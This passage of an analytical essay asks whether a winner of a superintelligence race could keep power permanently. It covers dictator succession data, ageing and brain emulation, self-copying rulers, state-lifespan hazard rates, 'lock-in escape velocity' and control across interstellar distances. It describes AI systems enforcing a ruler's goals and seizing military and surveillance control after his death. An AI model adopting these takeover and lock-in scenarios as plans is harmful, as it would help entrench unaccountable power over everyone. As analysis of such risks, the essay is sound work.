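But if the ruler names no successor, his death can start a power struggle. Several leading Communists competed to replace Stalin after he died in 1953. Georgy Malenkov was ahead at first, but his colleagues forced him out in February 1955. Nikita Khrushchev won, and his colleagues removed him in 1964. Even if a handover is peaceful, the new ruler may want different things from the old one.

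### The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), that succession is the main reason why the Soviet and Chinese regimes became less extreme. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people and still ruled until they died, without serious threats from inside their regimes. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his writing. The men who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes but didn't bring back mass murder. By 1985, the party had few reliable veterans of the Stalin years left, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. His moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up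 in 1991. China changed faster after Mao died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, in effect privatised farming and gradually moved the country towards a market economy.

Caplan concludes that these regimes changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain total control. He doesn't think the systems had become unworkable, since the regimes were most secure when living conditions were worst. He thinks the leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, but then it learns less from abroad and may fall so far behind that other countries can easily remove it.

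A world government would avoid this problem, because its future leaders couldn't visit a freer country or fall behind a rival. The heirs of a lab or state that had won might therefore stay more faithful than Stalin's did. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. But he considers it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the world, so he gives little weight to a race for superintelligence in his 5% estimate.

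Caplan has very few cases to work with, and he accepts that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically a single data point. In a blog post, Caplan (2010) wrote that if Stalin had been in Gorbachev's place, he would have murdered a few million people and would still be in power, like Kim Jong Il. Kim died the following year, and his son took over and kept the dictatorship going, which suggests that a closed regime can manage succession.

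### What usually follows a dictator's death

Most regimes survive the death of their leader. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with autocrats who left power in other ways. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) gives these results:

| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
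|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

A leader who dies of old age has usually defeated his rivals already, whereas a coup or revolt is a sign that the regime is in trouble, so comparing how regimes fare after each doesn't show that a leader's death protects them. The people around a dead leader also have a strong reason to cooperate, because they could all lose their privileges in a fight. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the prime minister took over instead and the political system stayed as it was. Regimes built around one person are more fragile. When the leader died, 22% of them collapsed, compared with 6% of regimes with strong institutions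 such as a party or an army.

These figures measure whether the same group stays in power under the same rules, not whether it keeps the dead leader's aims. The Communist Party ruled for decades after Stalin's death, but Khrushchev emptied most of the labour camps. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who ruled for twenty years or more. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2003) studies leaders' deaths in office, because their timing is roughly random, and finds that economic growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies. This suggests that the leader makes a difference even when the regime outlives him.

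A survival rate of 87% is also far too low for permanent rule. A regime that changed rulers every 16 years would go through 62,500 successions in a million years. To have an even chance of surviving them all, it would have to keep its risk of falling at each one below about one in 90,000.

Elected governments handle succession much better, since they routinely replace their leaders. But voters die too, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that each new generation can bring different views. A democracy could therefore last a very long time without preserving its founders' values.

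### Why ending ageing might add only four years

Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator's rule would lengthen only from about 12 years to about 16 if people didn't age. Sandberg used a statistical model of how a ruler's risk of losing power changes with age.

The effect is small because a dictator who doesn't age can still lose a war, a revolution or a power struggle. In a simple model, a ruler with a constant yearly risk *h* of losing power lasts 1/*h* years on average. An average of 12 years then means a yearly risk of 8.3%, and an average of 16 years means 6.25%. Ageing accounts for the difference of about 2.1 percentage points, or a quarter of the 8.3% risk.

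Ending ageing would matter much more to a ruler whose AI guards had already removed most of the other risks:

| Yearly risk from everything except ageing | Average rule with ageing | Average rule without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 12 years | 16 years |
| 0.625% | 37 years | 160 years |
| 0.0625% | 47 years | 1,600 years |

The model is crude because it ignores how the risk of dying rises with age. But it shows why Sandberg's average is a poor guide to a ruler with no serious enemies left. If other people can't remove him, ageing is the main obstacle to a very long rule.

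Long-ruling dictators already show the same pattern. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 181 autocrats, excluding monarchs, who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and 10% to coups. Among those who had also concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office, rising to 50% for those aged 65 or over. According to Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. This could be because dictators live longer or have become better at keeping power.

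Ending ageing might also change how often people rebel. A deputy who expects to inherit power in ten years has good reason to wait, but if the ruler will never die of old age, the deputy can only reach the top by removing him. But a deputy who didn't age either would risk losing centuries of life in a failed plot. A ruler with loyal AI could avoid the threat of a plot by replacing his deputies with it.

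### Longer life, emulation and imitation

Nobody can yet stop human ageing or emulate a human brain, but a winner with superintelligence might learn to do both. MacAskill expects that people in power would then have a stronger motive to keep it, since they could enjoy its benefits for much longer. Even a ruler who cared nothing about what happened after his death might want to rule for a million years if he could live that long.

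**A longer biological life** would preserve the ruler himself, so nobody would have to decide whether his replacement was really him. But he would still have only one body. If accidents, infections and assassins together had a one in 2,000 chance of killing him each year, he would live another 2,000 years on average, but his chance of surviving a million years would be about one in 10²¹⁷. For an even chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in 1.4 million. It is also unclear whether a human brain could work well after 800 years, even in a healthy body.

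If a ruler became a brain emulation and kept backups in many places, an assassin who destroyed one computer would erase only the ruler's memories since the last backup. But the ruler would have to trust the people or AI systems that ran the computers even more than a living dictator has to trust his doctors. They could pause him, alter him or feed him false news, and he might never notice.

The ruler might also doubt that the emulation would be him. Suppose a scan leaves his body unharmed, so that he and the emulation both remember being president. He has escaped death only if he regards the emulation's survival as his own. Otherwise, he has created an heir who knows all his secrets and wants to rule immediately.

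**An AI trained on the ruler's life** could learn from his speeches, orders and private conversations to act as he would have acted, without needing a brain scan. But if he lied in public and never wrote down what he really thought, the AI might learn the wrong lessons. He could correct its mistakes while he was alive, but nobody could check with him about problems that arose after his death.

He could instead give the AI his goals and let it choose its own methods. 80,000 Hours describes a system that takes control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity after the dictator dies and keeps pursuing his goals. Such a system wouldn't have to copy his bad temper or poor judgement. But he would have to know what his goals were. If he always said he wanted both a powerful party and a rich country, the AI might one day have to choose between them. An imitation of him would at least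 have some basis for guessing which he would have chosen.

Either kind of AI would also have to know when to take over. If it waited until the ruler was certainly dead, his carers could rule in his name once he became too confused to resist. If it took over as soon as he seemed confused, plotters could trigger the takeover by drugging him. The ruler might put off giving the AI any authority, for the same reason dictators put off naming human heirs.

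### A government of Stalins

A ruler could also copy himself. MacAskill gives the example of a Stalin who fills his government with copies of himself, and argues in an essay for Forethought that such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders didn't interfere. No new generation would replace the rulers, so there would be no successor like Khrushchev, who released many of Stalin's prisoners.

The copies would agree about communism, but they might not agree about who should be in charge. Stalin wanted power for himself, so each copy would want it for himself rather than for the others. A copy guarding a labour camp would remember ruling the Soviet Union and might wonder why another copy was in the Kremlin instead of him. The copies would also have good reason to distrust each other, since Stalin trusted almost nobody. The copy in the Kremlin would remember having old comrades shot because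 he thought they were dangerous, and he would know that the guard remembered it too.

Twelve copies in the Politburo could try taking turns, each leading for one year in every twelve, but each would have to give up power voluntarily at the end of his year. A million guards couldn't share the job this way, because some would have to wait nearly a million years.

Engineers could instead alter the copies so that they all wanted the Kremlin copy to rule, or reset them often enough that they never had time to resent him. This might work, but the regime would depend on the engineers giving the copies the right goals. If engineers could do that reliably, the ruler might be safer with AI officers who had never wanted power.

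Copies would also repeat the original's mistakes. In 1941, Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and a Politburo made up of his copies would probably have done the same. Similarity between copies could also help rebels. Human plotters often fail because they don't know whether others will join them. But if the guards were copies of one another, a guard who decided it was a good time to rebel could expect many of the others to decide the same.

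### Wanting the same things for centuries

A single undying ruler would avoid these conflicts, but he might not want the same things after 500 years. Khrushchev helped carry out Stalin's purges in the 1930s and then denounced them in 1956. He may have changed his mind or hidden his doubts until it was safe to express them, but either way the change didn't require a new generation. If an undying ruler had a 2% chance of fundamentally changing his aims in each decade, he would have a 13% chance of keeping them for a thousand years. The risk might be lower for a dictator who never had to listen to anyone who disagreed with him.

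A ruler could also try to make his values permanent by modifying his own mind. MacAskill thinks this would be easiest for digital people, because engineers could edit the code or weights that contain their preferences. With enough progress in neuroscience, biological people might do it too. For example, a religious zealot could make himself permanently certain that his religion was true, and a political extremist could give himself an unshakeable preference for his party.

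Fixing a belief is dangerous because it stops the ruler from learning. If Stalin had made himself certain that Hitler would never attack, he couldn't have ordered a defence even after German tanks crossed the border. A ruler who fixes only a preference can still learn new ways to satisfy it, but he has to decide how specific to make the preference. If he makes himself want as many steelworks as possible, he may keep building them long after people stop using steel. If he makes himself want his country to be "great", his idea of greatness can change, and his policies may change with it.

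He would also preserve whatever state of mind he was in at the time. If he modified himself the week after an assassination attempt, he might make his suspicion of everyone permanent. He could first test the change on an emulated copy of himself, but the copy might want to rule in his place.

The person who carried out the modification would have enormous power, because an engineer who could make the ruler permanently loyal to the party could make him permanently loyal to the engineer instead. The ruler might not want to undo the change afterwards.

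Self-modification might also make it easier for a ruler to share power. If he could permanently give himself the desire to keep a promise, and prove to his allies that he had done so, he could reassure them in a way that no past dictator could. They would have to insist on the change while they were still strong enough to refuse him.

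## What the lifespans of past states and institutions show

A ruler who never died and never changed his mind would still need his state to last. The first states appeared about 5,000 years ago, so no state has lasted even 1% of a million years.

Researchers have applied survival analysis, which doctors use to measure the risk of death, to the lifespans of states. It estimates a hazard rate, which for a state is the chance that it will end in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. In humans, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). If the hazard rate for states were constant instead, a 300-year-old state would be no more likely to fall next year than a new one. Permanent control requires a hazard rate that is extremely low or keeps falling.

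### Empires, states and companies

Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) studied empires from a period of more than 3,000 years and found that their rate of collapse didn't depend on their age. The sample included 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Kemp points out in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that the sample stops at AD 600 and misses some earlier empires.

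Kemp helped build a larger database, which Scheffer and colleagues used in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) to study 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. They found that a state's risk of ending rises for about 200 years and then levels off. A second database of 291 societies gave a similar result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

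The levelling off doesn't prove that old states stop becoming more fragile. Suppose 99 out of 100 states have a 1% chance of falling each year, and the other has a 0.01% chance. After 1,000 years, nearly all the survivors will be the sturdier kind, and the average risk will have dropped from about 1% to 0.015% even though no state has become safer. In the same way, each state's risk could keep rising while the average stayed level, because the weakest states tend to fall first.

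*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counts a company as dead when it stops reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of these deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. By this measure, a lab taken over by a government would count as dead even if its AI systems kept running.

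| | Sample | How the risk changes with age | Typical life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empires | 41 | Constant | 220 years on average |
| States | 324 | Rises for about 200 years, then levels off | About 200 years on average |
| Companies | 26,561 | Roughly constant | Half disappear within about 10 years |

These results can change a lot depending on how researchers treat companies and states that still exist. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that no longer existed, half had lasted seven years or less. Including companies that still existed raised that figure to between 10 and 12 years. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains that Scheffer's team left out modern states, partly because many still exist and partly because they work so differently from earlier ones.

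### From 220 years to a billion

If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). An average life of 220 years means a hazard rate of 1/220, or about 0.45% a year.

| Time span | Chance of lasting that long at the empires' rate | Yearly risk that gives a 90% chance | Compared with the empires' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1% | 1 in 9,500 | 43 times lower |
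| 10,000 years | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 95,000 | 430 times lower |
| 1 million years | 10⁻¹⁹⁷⁴ | 1 in 9.5 million | 43,000 times lower |
| 1 billion years | Less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 9.5 billion | 43 million times lower |

An ordinary empire therefore has essentially no chance of lasting 10,000 years, let alone a billion. For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to have only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of ending each year.

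But a constant rate that fits a few decades or centuries can be badly wrong over longer periods. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies had the same hazard rate as the companies they studied, about 4,500 would survive for 100 years and none for 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old. These firms may have had much lower hazard rates than the average listed company. A superintelligent regime might also differ from the average empire, so the tiny numbers in the table are not forecasts for it.

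### What lasted in the longest-lived institutions

The Catholic Church has lasted for almost 2,000 years, even though the papacy lost nearly all its territory to Italy in 1870, but some of its views have changed. In 1864, Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone should be free to choose a religion. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom. Many of Pius's beliefs survived in the Church, but he would probably have been appalled by that declaration.

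Japan's imperial house has a documented line going back to about the sixth century, but for most of the period from 1192 to 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed the country in the emperor's name. The constitution of 1947 gives the emperor no powers of government. The family may have lasted so long partly because it had so little power. A new shogun had no need to remove an emperor who couldn't stop him and who made his rule look legitimate. The family's survival is therefore a poor model for a developer of superintelligence that wants to keep control.

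The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi lasted from 578 until 2006, when it went into liquidation and another company bought its assets. It had mostly built temples, which Japanese Buddhists have wanted since the sixth century. It would be harder for a superintelligent state to keep to such stable work, because it would have to govern everything.

The figures for states also depend on what counts as survival. Kemp counts both a change of dynasty in China and Rome's change from a republic to an empire as the end of a state. When the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, they kept the office of emperor and the civil service examinations, so an official could have kept doing much the same job, but the Ming family lost power. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, describes a stricter version of the database in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Rome's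 change of government would not count as an end under that definition, although it mattered greatly to anyone who wanted to preserve the republic.

Long-lived institutions are also easy to find because they still exist. If 10,000 institutions lasted 220 years on average, and their chance of ending each year didn't change with age, about 11 would reach 1,500 years by luck. On the same assumptions, three or four of the 324 states in the larger study would reach 1,000 years. A few very old institutions are therefore no evidence that anyone has found a way to make institutions permanent.

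The database omits some of the best candidates for exceptional stability, though. Kemp left out 30 societies because it was unclear whether they were states or when they began and ended. These include the Papal States and the Venetian Empire, which both lasted about a thousand years by common estimates.

### Four causes of past collapses

Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability, because AGI could remove the causes of instability. They discuss four of these causes but don't claim that the list is complete.

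The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their native allies after about a century. Outsiders can also change a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign countries that could intervene.

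Rulers have also aged and died, and new rulers with new aims have replaced them. This turnover might stop if rulers lived indefinitely or AI systems took over from them.

New technologies can favour different values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this kind of disruption to end when there is nothing important left to invent. Even before then, an already dominant regime could adopt new inventions itself.

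The last cause is internal rebellion, which loyal AI soldiers and officials might prevent.

Natural disasters would still be a danger. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural risks have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster would be about 63% over a million years. But an AI civilisation could survive many disasters that would kill humans. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and destroy crops. AI systems don't need crops, could run on nuclear power, and can't catch human diseases. However, a disaster could bring down a regime without coming close to ending civilisation.

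### Hanson's objection about competition

The economist Robin Hanson criticised Holden Karnofsky's claim that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. Karnofsky replied in *Weak point in “most important century”* by listing reasons why past governments couldn't keep things as they were. Most resemble the causes that Finnveden and colleagues discuss. He added that governments have had only a limited ability to monitor their societies, and that many want to improve things instead of preserving them.

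Karnofsky thinks technology could remove all of these sources of change. For example, a government could run a society of digital people in a virtual world that reset itself whenever anything important changed. But he accepts that technology might not end competition between societies, which was Hanson's main point. A government with total control at home could still face an attack from outside.

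As Karnofsky describes Hanson's view, competition would lead to a world where the population grows until beings have to work almost all the time to survive, and the most productive and aggressive would take over most of the galaxy. This future might be quite predictable, but the first developer of superintelligence wouldn't control it.

Karnofsky gives three ways military competition could end. A lead of a few months in AI could amount to a lead of several centuries in technology, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could prove easy to defend. Only the first would give one winner control of everything. He says he is far from confident in his thinking about this.

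Competition might also continue inside a world government. Suppose two of its agencies start at equal size, and one grows 1% a year faster because it is better at getting computers. After 1,000 years, it would be about 21,000 times as large as the other. A ruler who wanted to keep the original balance would have to stop this, even if both agencies were loyal and nobody was fighting.

### When there is nothing left to invent

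Finnveden and colleagues use "technological maturity" to mean the point at which no major technology is left to invent. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that inventions would become less frequent even before then, because fewer possibilities would be left to explore. He also expects advanced AI to predict the effects of plans much better, so rulers would rarely lose power through their own mistakes.

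Finnveden and colleagues think values might even stabilise without much deliberate effort. This could happen if technological maturity coincided with human immortality, reliable alignment that takes few resources, and AI systems that were equally good at gaining resources whatever their goals. Then new inventions, new generations and competition would no longer give one set of values an advantage over another.

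But the period before maturity could be unusually dangerous. AGI could think much faster than humans and speed up wars, inventions and political change. If events that could bring down a state came 100 times as often, an empire with an average life of 220 years would last about two years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers might therefore have to make society much more stable just to keep power for a normal human lifetime.

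It could also be hard to tell when the danger from inventions was over. Suppose a state has gone ten centuries without a disruptive invention. Laplace's rule of succession estimates future risk from such a record by assuming that every possible chance of disruption per century was equally likely at the start. It gives a 52% chance (11/21) that the next ten centuries will also be free of disruption, but only about a one in a million chance that the next billion years will be. More confidence would require evidence beyond the record itself, such as physics showing that some inventions are impossible.

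People could still find new ways to use existing technologies after everything possible had been invented. Chess players have used essentially the same rules for centuries and still find new strategies. In a technologically mature world, rebels might combine an old religion, an ordinary communications network and a well-known weapon in a new way.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler might not need a hazard rate as low as 10⁻¹⁰ at the start. In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, a world government uses ten secure years to obtain another 20, then uses those 20 to obtain another 40, and so on.

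Suppose a regime has already lasted ten years, and each doubling of its time in power carries a 5% risk of failure. It takes 30 doublings to pass ten billion years, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The regime's risk is about 0.5% a year between its tenth and twentieth years, slightly higher than an ordinary empire's, but this yearly risk halves with each later doubling.

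If the regime could secure only another ten years each time, with the same 5% risk, it would have a 0.6% chance of reaching its thousandth year. With doublings, it would have a 71% chance.

Still, 0.95 multiplied by itself enough times eventually gets as close to zero as anyone likes. If *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on are the chances of failure in successive periods, the chance of surviving forever is:

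(1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × (1 − *q*₃) × …

As long as failure is never certain in any one period, the chance of never failing is greater than zero only if *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + … is finite, where each *q* is the chance of failing in that period after surviving the earlier ones. Daepp and colleagues apply the same principle when they say that every company eventually dies only if the hazard, added up over all time, is infinite.

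| Risk in each successive doubling | Chance of passing ten billion years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, … | 1 in a billion | 0 |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, … | 21% | 0 |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.7%, 1.25%, … (5% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, …) | 82% | 0 |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625%, … (halved each time) | 90% | 90% |

A regime with a constant 1% risk of ending each time its age doubled would have a 74% chance of lasting ten billion years. But a regime whose yearly risk stopped falling would probably end much sooner.

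Past empires did not reduce their yearly risk of falling as they aged. With a constant hazard rate and an average life of 220 years, each doubling of an empire's age was riskier than the one before. A 100-year-old empire had a 37% chance of falling before it reached 200, a 200-year-old empire had a 60% chance of falling before 400, and a 400-year-old empire had an 84% chance of falling before 800. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that Chinese emperors' reigns also ended at a constant rate for over two millennia.

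A winner would have to do something that these rulers couldn't, such as replacing its human guards with reliable AI systems in its first decade and spreading those systems around the world over the next two. Finnveden and colleagues point out that working in stages would let it delay some of the costs, learn from experience and wait before deciding exactly which values to preserve. Small early steps could therefore lead to lock-in without anyone choosing it at a particular moment.

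Survival alone doesn't make a regime's next period safer. If we knew only how long a regime had lasted, Laplace's rule would give it about a 50% chance of lasting that long again, whatever its age. A higher estimate would require independent evidence that its protections were improving. They would also have to keep improving. If the best possible defences still left a one in a million risk of losing power each year, the regime would last another million years on average, however long it had already ruled.

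### Causes of failure that nobody has listed

Removing the familiar causes of collapse might not make a state much sturdier. Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effects depend on what is happening inside a society. If a state has become fragile, preventing an invasion may only delay its collapse until the next drought.

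Scheffer's team doesn't know why the risk rises during a state's first two centuries. Resilience mentions several possibilities, including growing inequality, conflict between elites, environmental damage and disease in crowded cities. In the south-western United States, for example, Pueblo farming societies went through repeated crises between about AD 700 and 1285, and took longer to recover each time. Crop failure and disease wouldn't threaten a state run by AI in the same way, but people with authority over its AI could still fight one another.

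Unlisted causes of collapse could matter a great deal even if they were rare. Suppose the four main causes produced 99% of past collapses, and a winner eliminated them completely. If the other causes stayed as common as before, the average lifespan of an empire would rise from 220 years to 22,000. Eliminating 99.99% of the risk would raise it to 2.2 million years. For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, the winner would have to eliminate all but about one part in 43 million of the risk.

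AI might reduce the unlisted risks too, since a state that could recognise new dangers wouldn't need to know them all in advance. But it could also create risks that no past state faced, such as a software update that turns an entire automated army against its ruler at once.

The historical record is too short to show whether a yearly risk of collapse as low as 10⁻¹⁰ is possible. The 324 states lasted roughly 65,000 years in total. Even if none of them had ever collapsed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that their yearly risk was below about one in 22,000. Showing that it was below 10⁻¹⁰ would take a total of 30 billion years without a collapse, or more than 90 million years for each state.

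The argument for such a low risk therefore has to rest on how the regime would work, and anyone who accepts it has to allow for mistakes in it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument overlooks something that would destroy the regime about once every 10,000 years. The chance of lasting a billion years is then at most 70%, however many copies and guards the regime has. It could still be close to 70%, because if the argument is right, the regime wouldn't fail just because past empires were short-lived.

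## Control across interstellar distances

Even a regime with a tiny yearly risk of collapse would eventually lose the Earth. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that the ageing Sun will make the planet uninhabitable for plants and animals in one to two billion years and swallow it in seven to eight billion. A regime run by AI would have to leave unless it could survive there longer than people could or find a way to protect the planet, either of which might be possible.

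A civilisation that only wanted to survive could settle a few neighbouring solar systems and keep in touch with a delay of a few years. But a winning developer that wants to leave no room for rivals has good reason to spread much further, even though distant settlements will be harder to control.

### How long an order takes

As far as physicists know, no message can travel faster than light.

| Route | One-way message | Question and answer |
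|---|---|---|
| Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | About 100,000 years | 200,000 years |
| Earth to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news hadn't yet crossed the Atlantic. An order sent across the Milky Way would take about 20 times as long as recorded history. If a settlement on the far side discovered how to build a dangerous weapon and asked whether it should, it would have to decide long before the answer arrived.

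Some galaxies are too far away for any message sent today to ever reach them, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate. The limit is called the event horizon, and most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now.

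Two-way contact has half that range, because a message and its reply together can cover only 15 billion light years. Halving the radius cuts the volume to an eighth (½³), so about seven-eighths of the galaxies that a message could reach today could never reply. If the winner sent settlers to those galaxies, it would never learn whether they had arrived. These limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps its present strength.

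### Six hours of sunlight

Sending settlers to other galaxies might take surprisingly little energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send a self-copying machine to every galaxy within reach. Robots would first take apart Mercury and turn about half of it into mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each new collector would power more mining, so taking the planet apart would take only about 31 years. The collectors would then power giant electromagnetic guns, or similar launchers, that fire probes directly at their destinations.

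Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator, a machine with its own AI that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and whatever else it needed. Most of the probe's remaining mass would be fuel for stopping.

| Rocket used to stop | Mass of each probe | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
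| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fusion plan would use 1.5 billion probes, two for each galaxy, and about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The six hours cover only the launch energy, and the longest journeys would take billions of years. On arrival, each replicator would build its own solar collectors and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators could then settle nearly every reachable star.

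Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is *e*^(*dA*ρ), where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. The most distant galaxies need about 31 probes each, which they round up to 40. Ten times as much dangerous dust would make the exponent ten times as large, and each of those galaxies would then need about 700 trillion probes.

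The amount of fuel a rocket needs is just as sensitive to its exhaust speed. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission rocket has to start with about a million times the mass of its replicator. If its exhaust were half as fast, it would have to start with about a trillion times the mass, or roughly 30 million tonnes for a 30-gram replicator.

A heavier replicator would make less difference. Even if each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, like a self-copying probe designed in 1980, the civilisation could collect the energy in about 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket. But nobody can yet build a replicator of either size, and Sandberg describes the plan as a proof that such expansion is physically possible. A winner that had already seized the solar system's resources could attempt the expansion alone.

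### Values instead of orders

A probe bound for another galaxy has to carry its goal, but storing it would add almost no weight. Armstrong and Sandberg note that DNA can store about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, the archive of 10¹⁵ bits in the earlier example would weigh about a millionth of a gram, and even eleven copies would add less than one part in a million to the replicator's weight.

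A ruler on Earth couldn't command the settlement that this probe built, but his values could still govern it if its AI systems kept pursuing the goal he had installed. This limit matters most to a ruler who wants personal obedience. Even if he were immortal, he couldn't govern a settlement 10,000 light years away, whereas a constitution could in principle govern it from the day the settlers arrived.

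He might try to keep some control by sending updates. Forethought suggests that a spacecraft could carry an AGI that builds radio telescopes at its destination and listens for instructions. The ruler could then correct a mistake in the original goal, except in galaxies his messages could never reach. But suppose two factions 100 light years apart each have a valid signing key and tell every settlement to ignore the other. If each settlement obeys whichever message arrives first, the settlements will split between the factions according to which is nearer.

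Finnveden and colleagues think settlements could stay faithful without further orders if each expedition had stable values. The settlements' methods might still diverge, so they would also carry a fixed procedure for settling differences. Suppose two settlements start with the same constitution, and after 100,000 years one lets copied minds vote while the other bans copying. If both then expand to the same star, they have to decide whose rule applies there. Without consulting Earth, they could follow a procedure that requires them to restart the constitution's original AI judge, present their evidence to it, and obey its ruling.

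Each side would still have to check that the other had restarted the right judge and would obey it. They could compare their copies of the judge bit by bit, but this wouldn't reveal whether a side that expected to lose had already sent warships. A simpler rule, such as letting whoever arrived first keep the star, would leave less to argue about, but only if they agreed on who arrived first.

The winner would have to choose such rules early. Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so missing or bad rules could cause enormous waste. An 80,000 Hours interview likewise suggests deciding what should be true for all our descendants before they spread too far apart to coordinate.

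### If one settlement in a million deviates

Suppose the winner has a million settlements, and sabotage or a software flaw gives one of them a different goal. That settlement also starts to grow faster than the others, perhaps because it puts all its resources into expansion and none into enforcing the constitution. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars. If each settlement occupies one star, the loyal settlements have room to double in number about 53 times.

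| How much more often the deviants double | Their share when every star is occupied |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00014% |
| 10% | 0.004% |
| 50% | About 95% |
| 100% | More than 99.99% |

A small advantage hardly matters because the stars run out before it can add up, but a group with a large advantage can take nearly all of them. In the calculation, both groups can reach any free star. In reality, a deviant settlement surrounded by loyal ones would soon run out of free stars, while one at the edge could keep expanding.

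Even if the deviants never grew faster, the winner's control would be incomplete. If they held one star in a million, they would still have 10¹⁶ stars, as many as in 40,000 galaxies like the Milky Way.

### Why the fastest might inherit the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) assumes that settlers' values differ or can change, that each settlement is free to act on its own, and that whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Under these assumptions, he expects the settlements that expand fastest to claim the new territory, and their descendants to do the same.

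In his model, a settlement grows for *s* years and then launches seeds, small ships that can start new settlements. The expected number that survive the journey is:

*G* = *R*(*s*) ÷ (*C* × *A*)

*R*(*s*) is the amount of resources the settlement can use for seeds after *s* years, *C* is the amount each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If the next star is *x* light years away and seeds travel at speed *v*, the frontier advances at an average speed of *x* ÷ (*s* + *x*/*v*).

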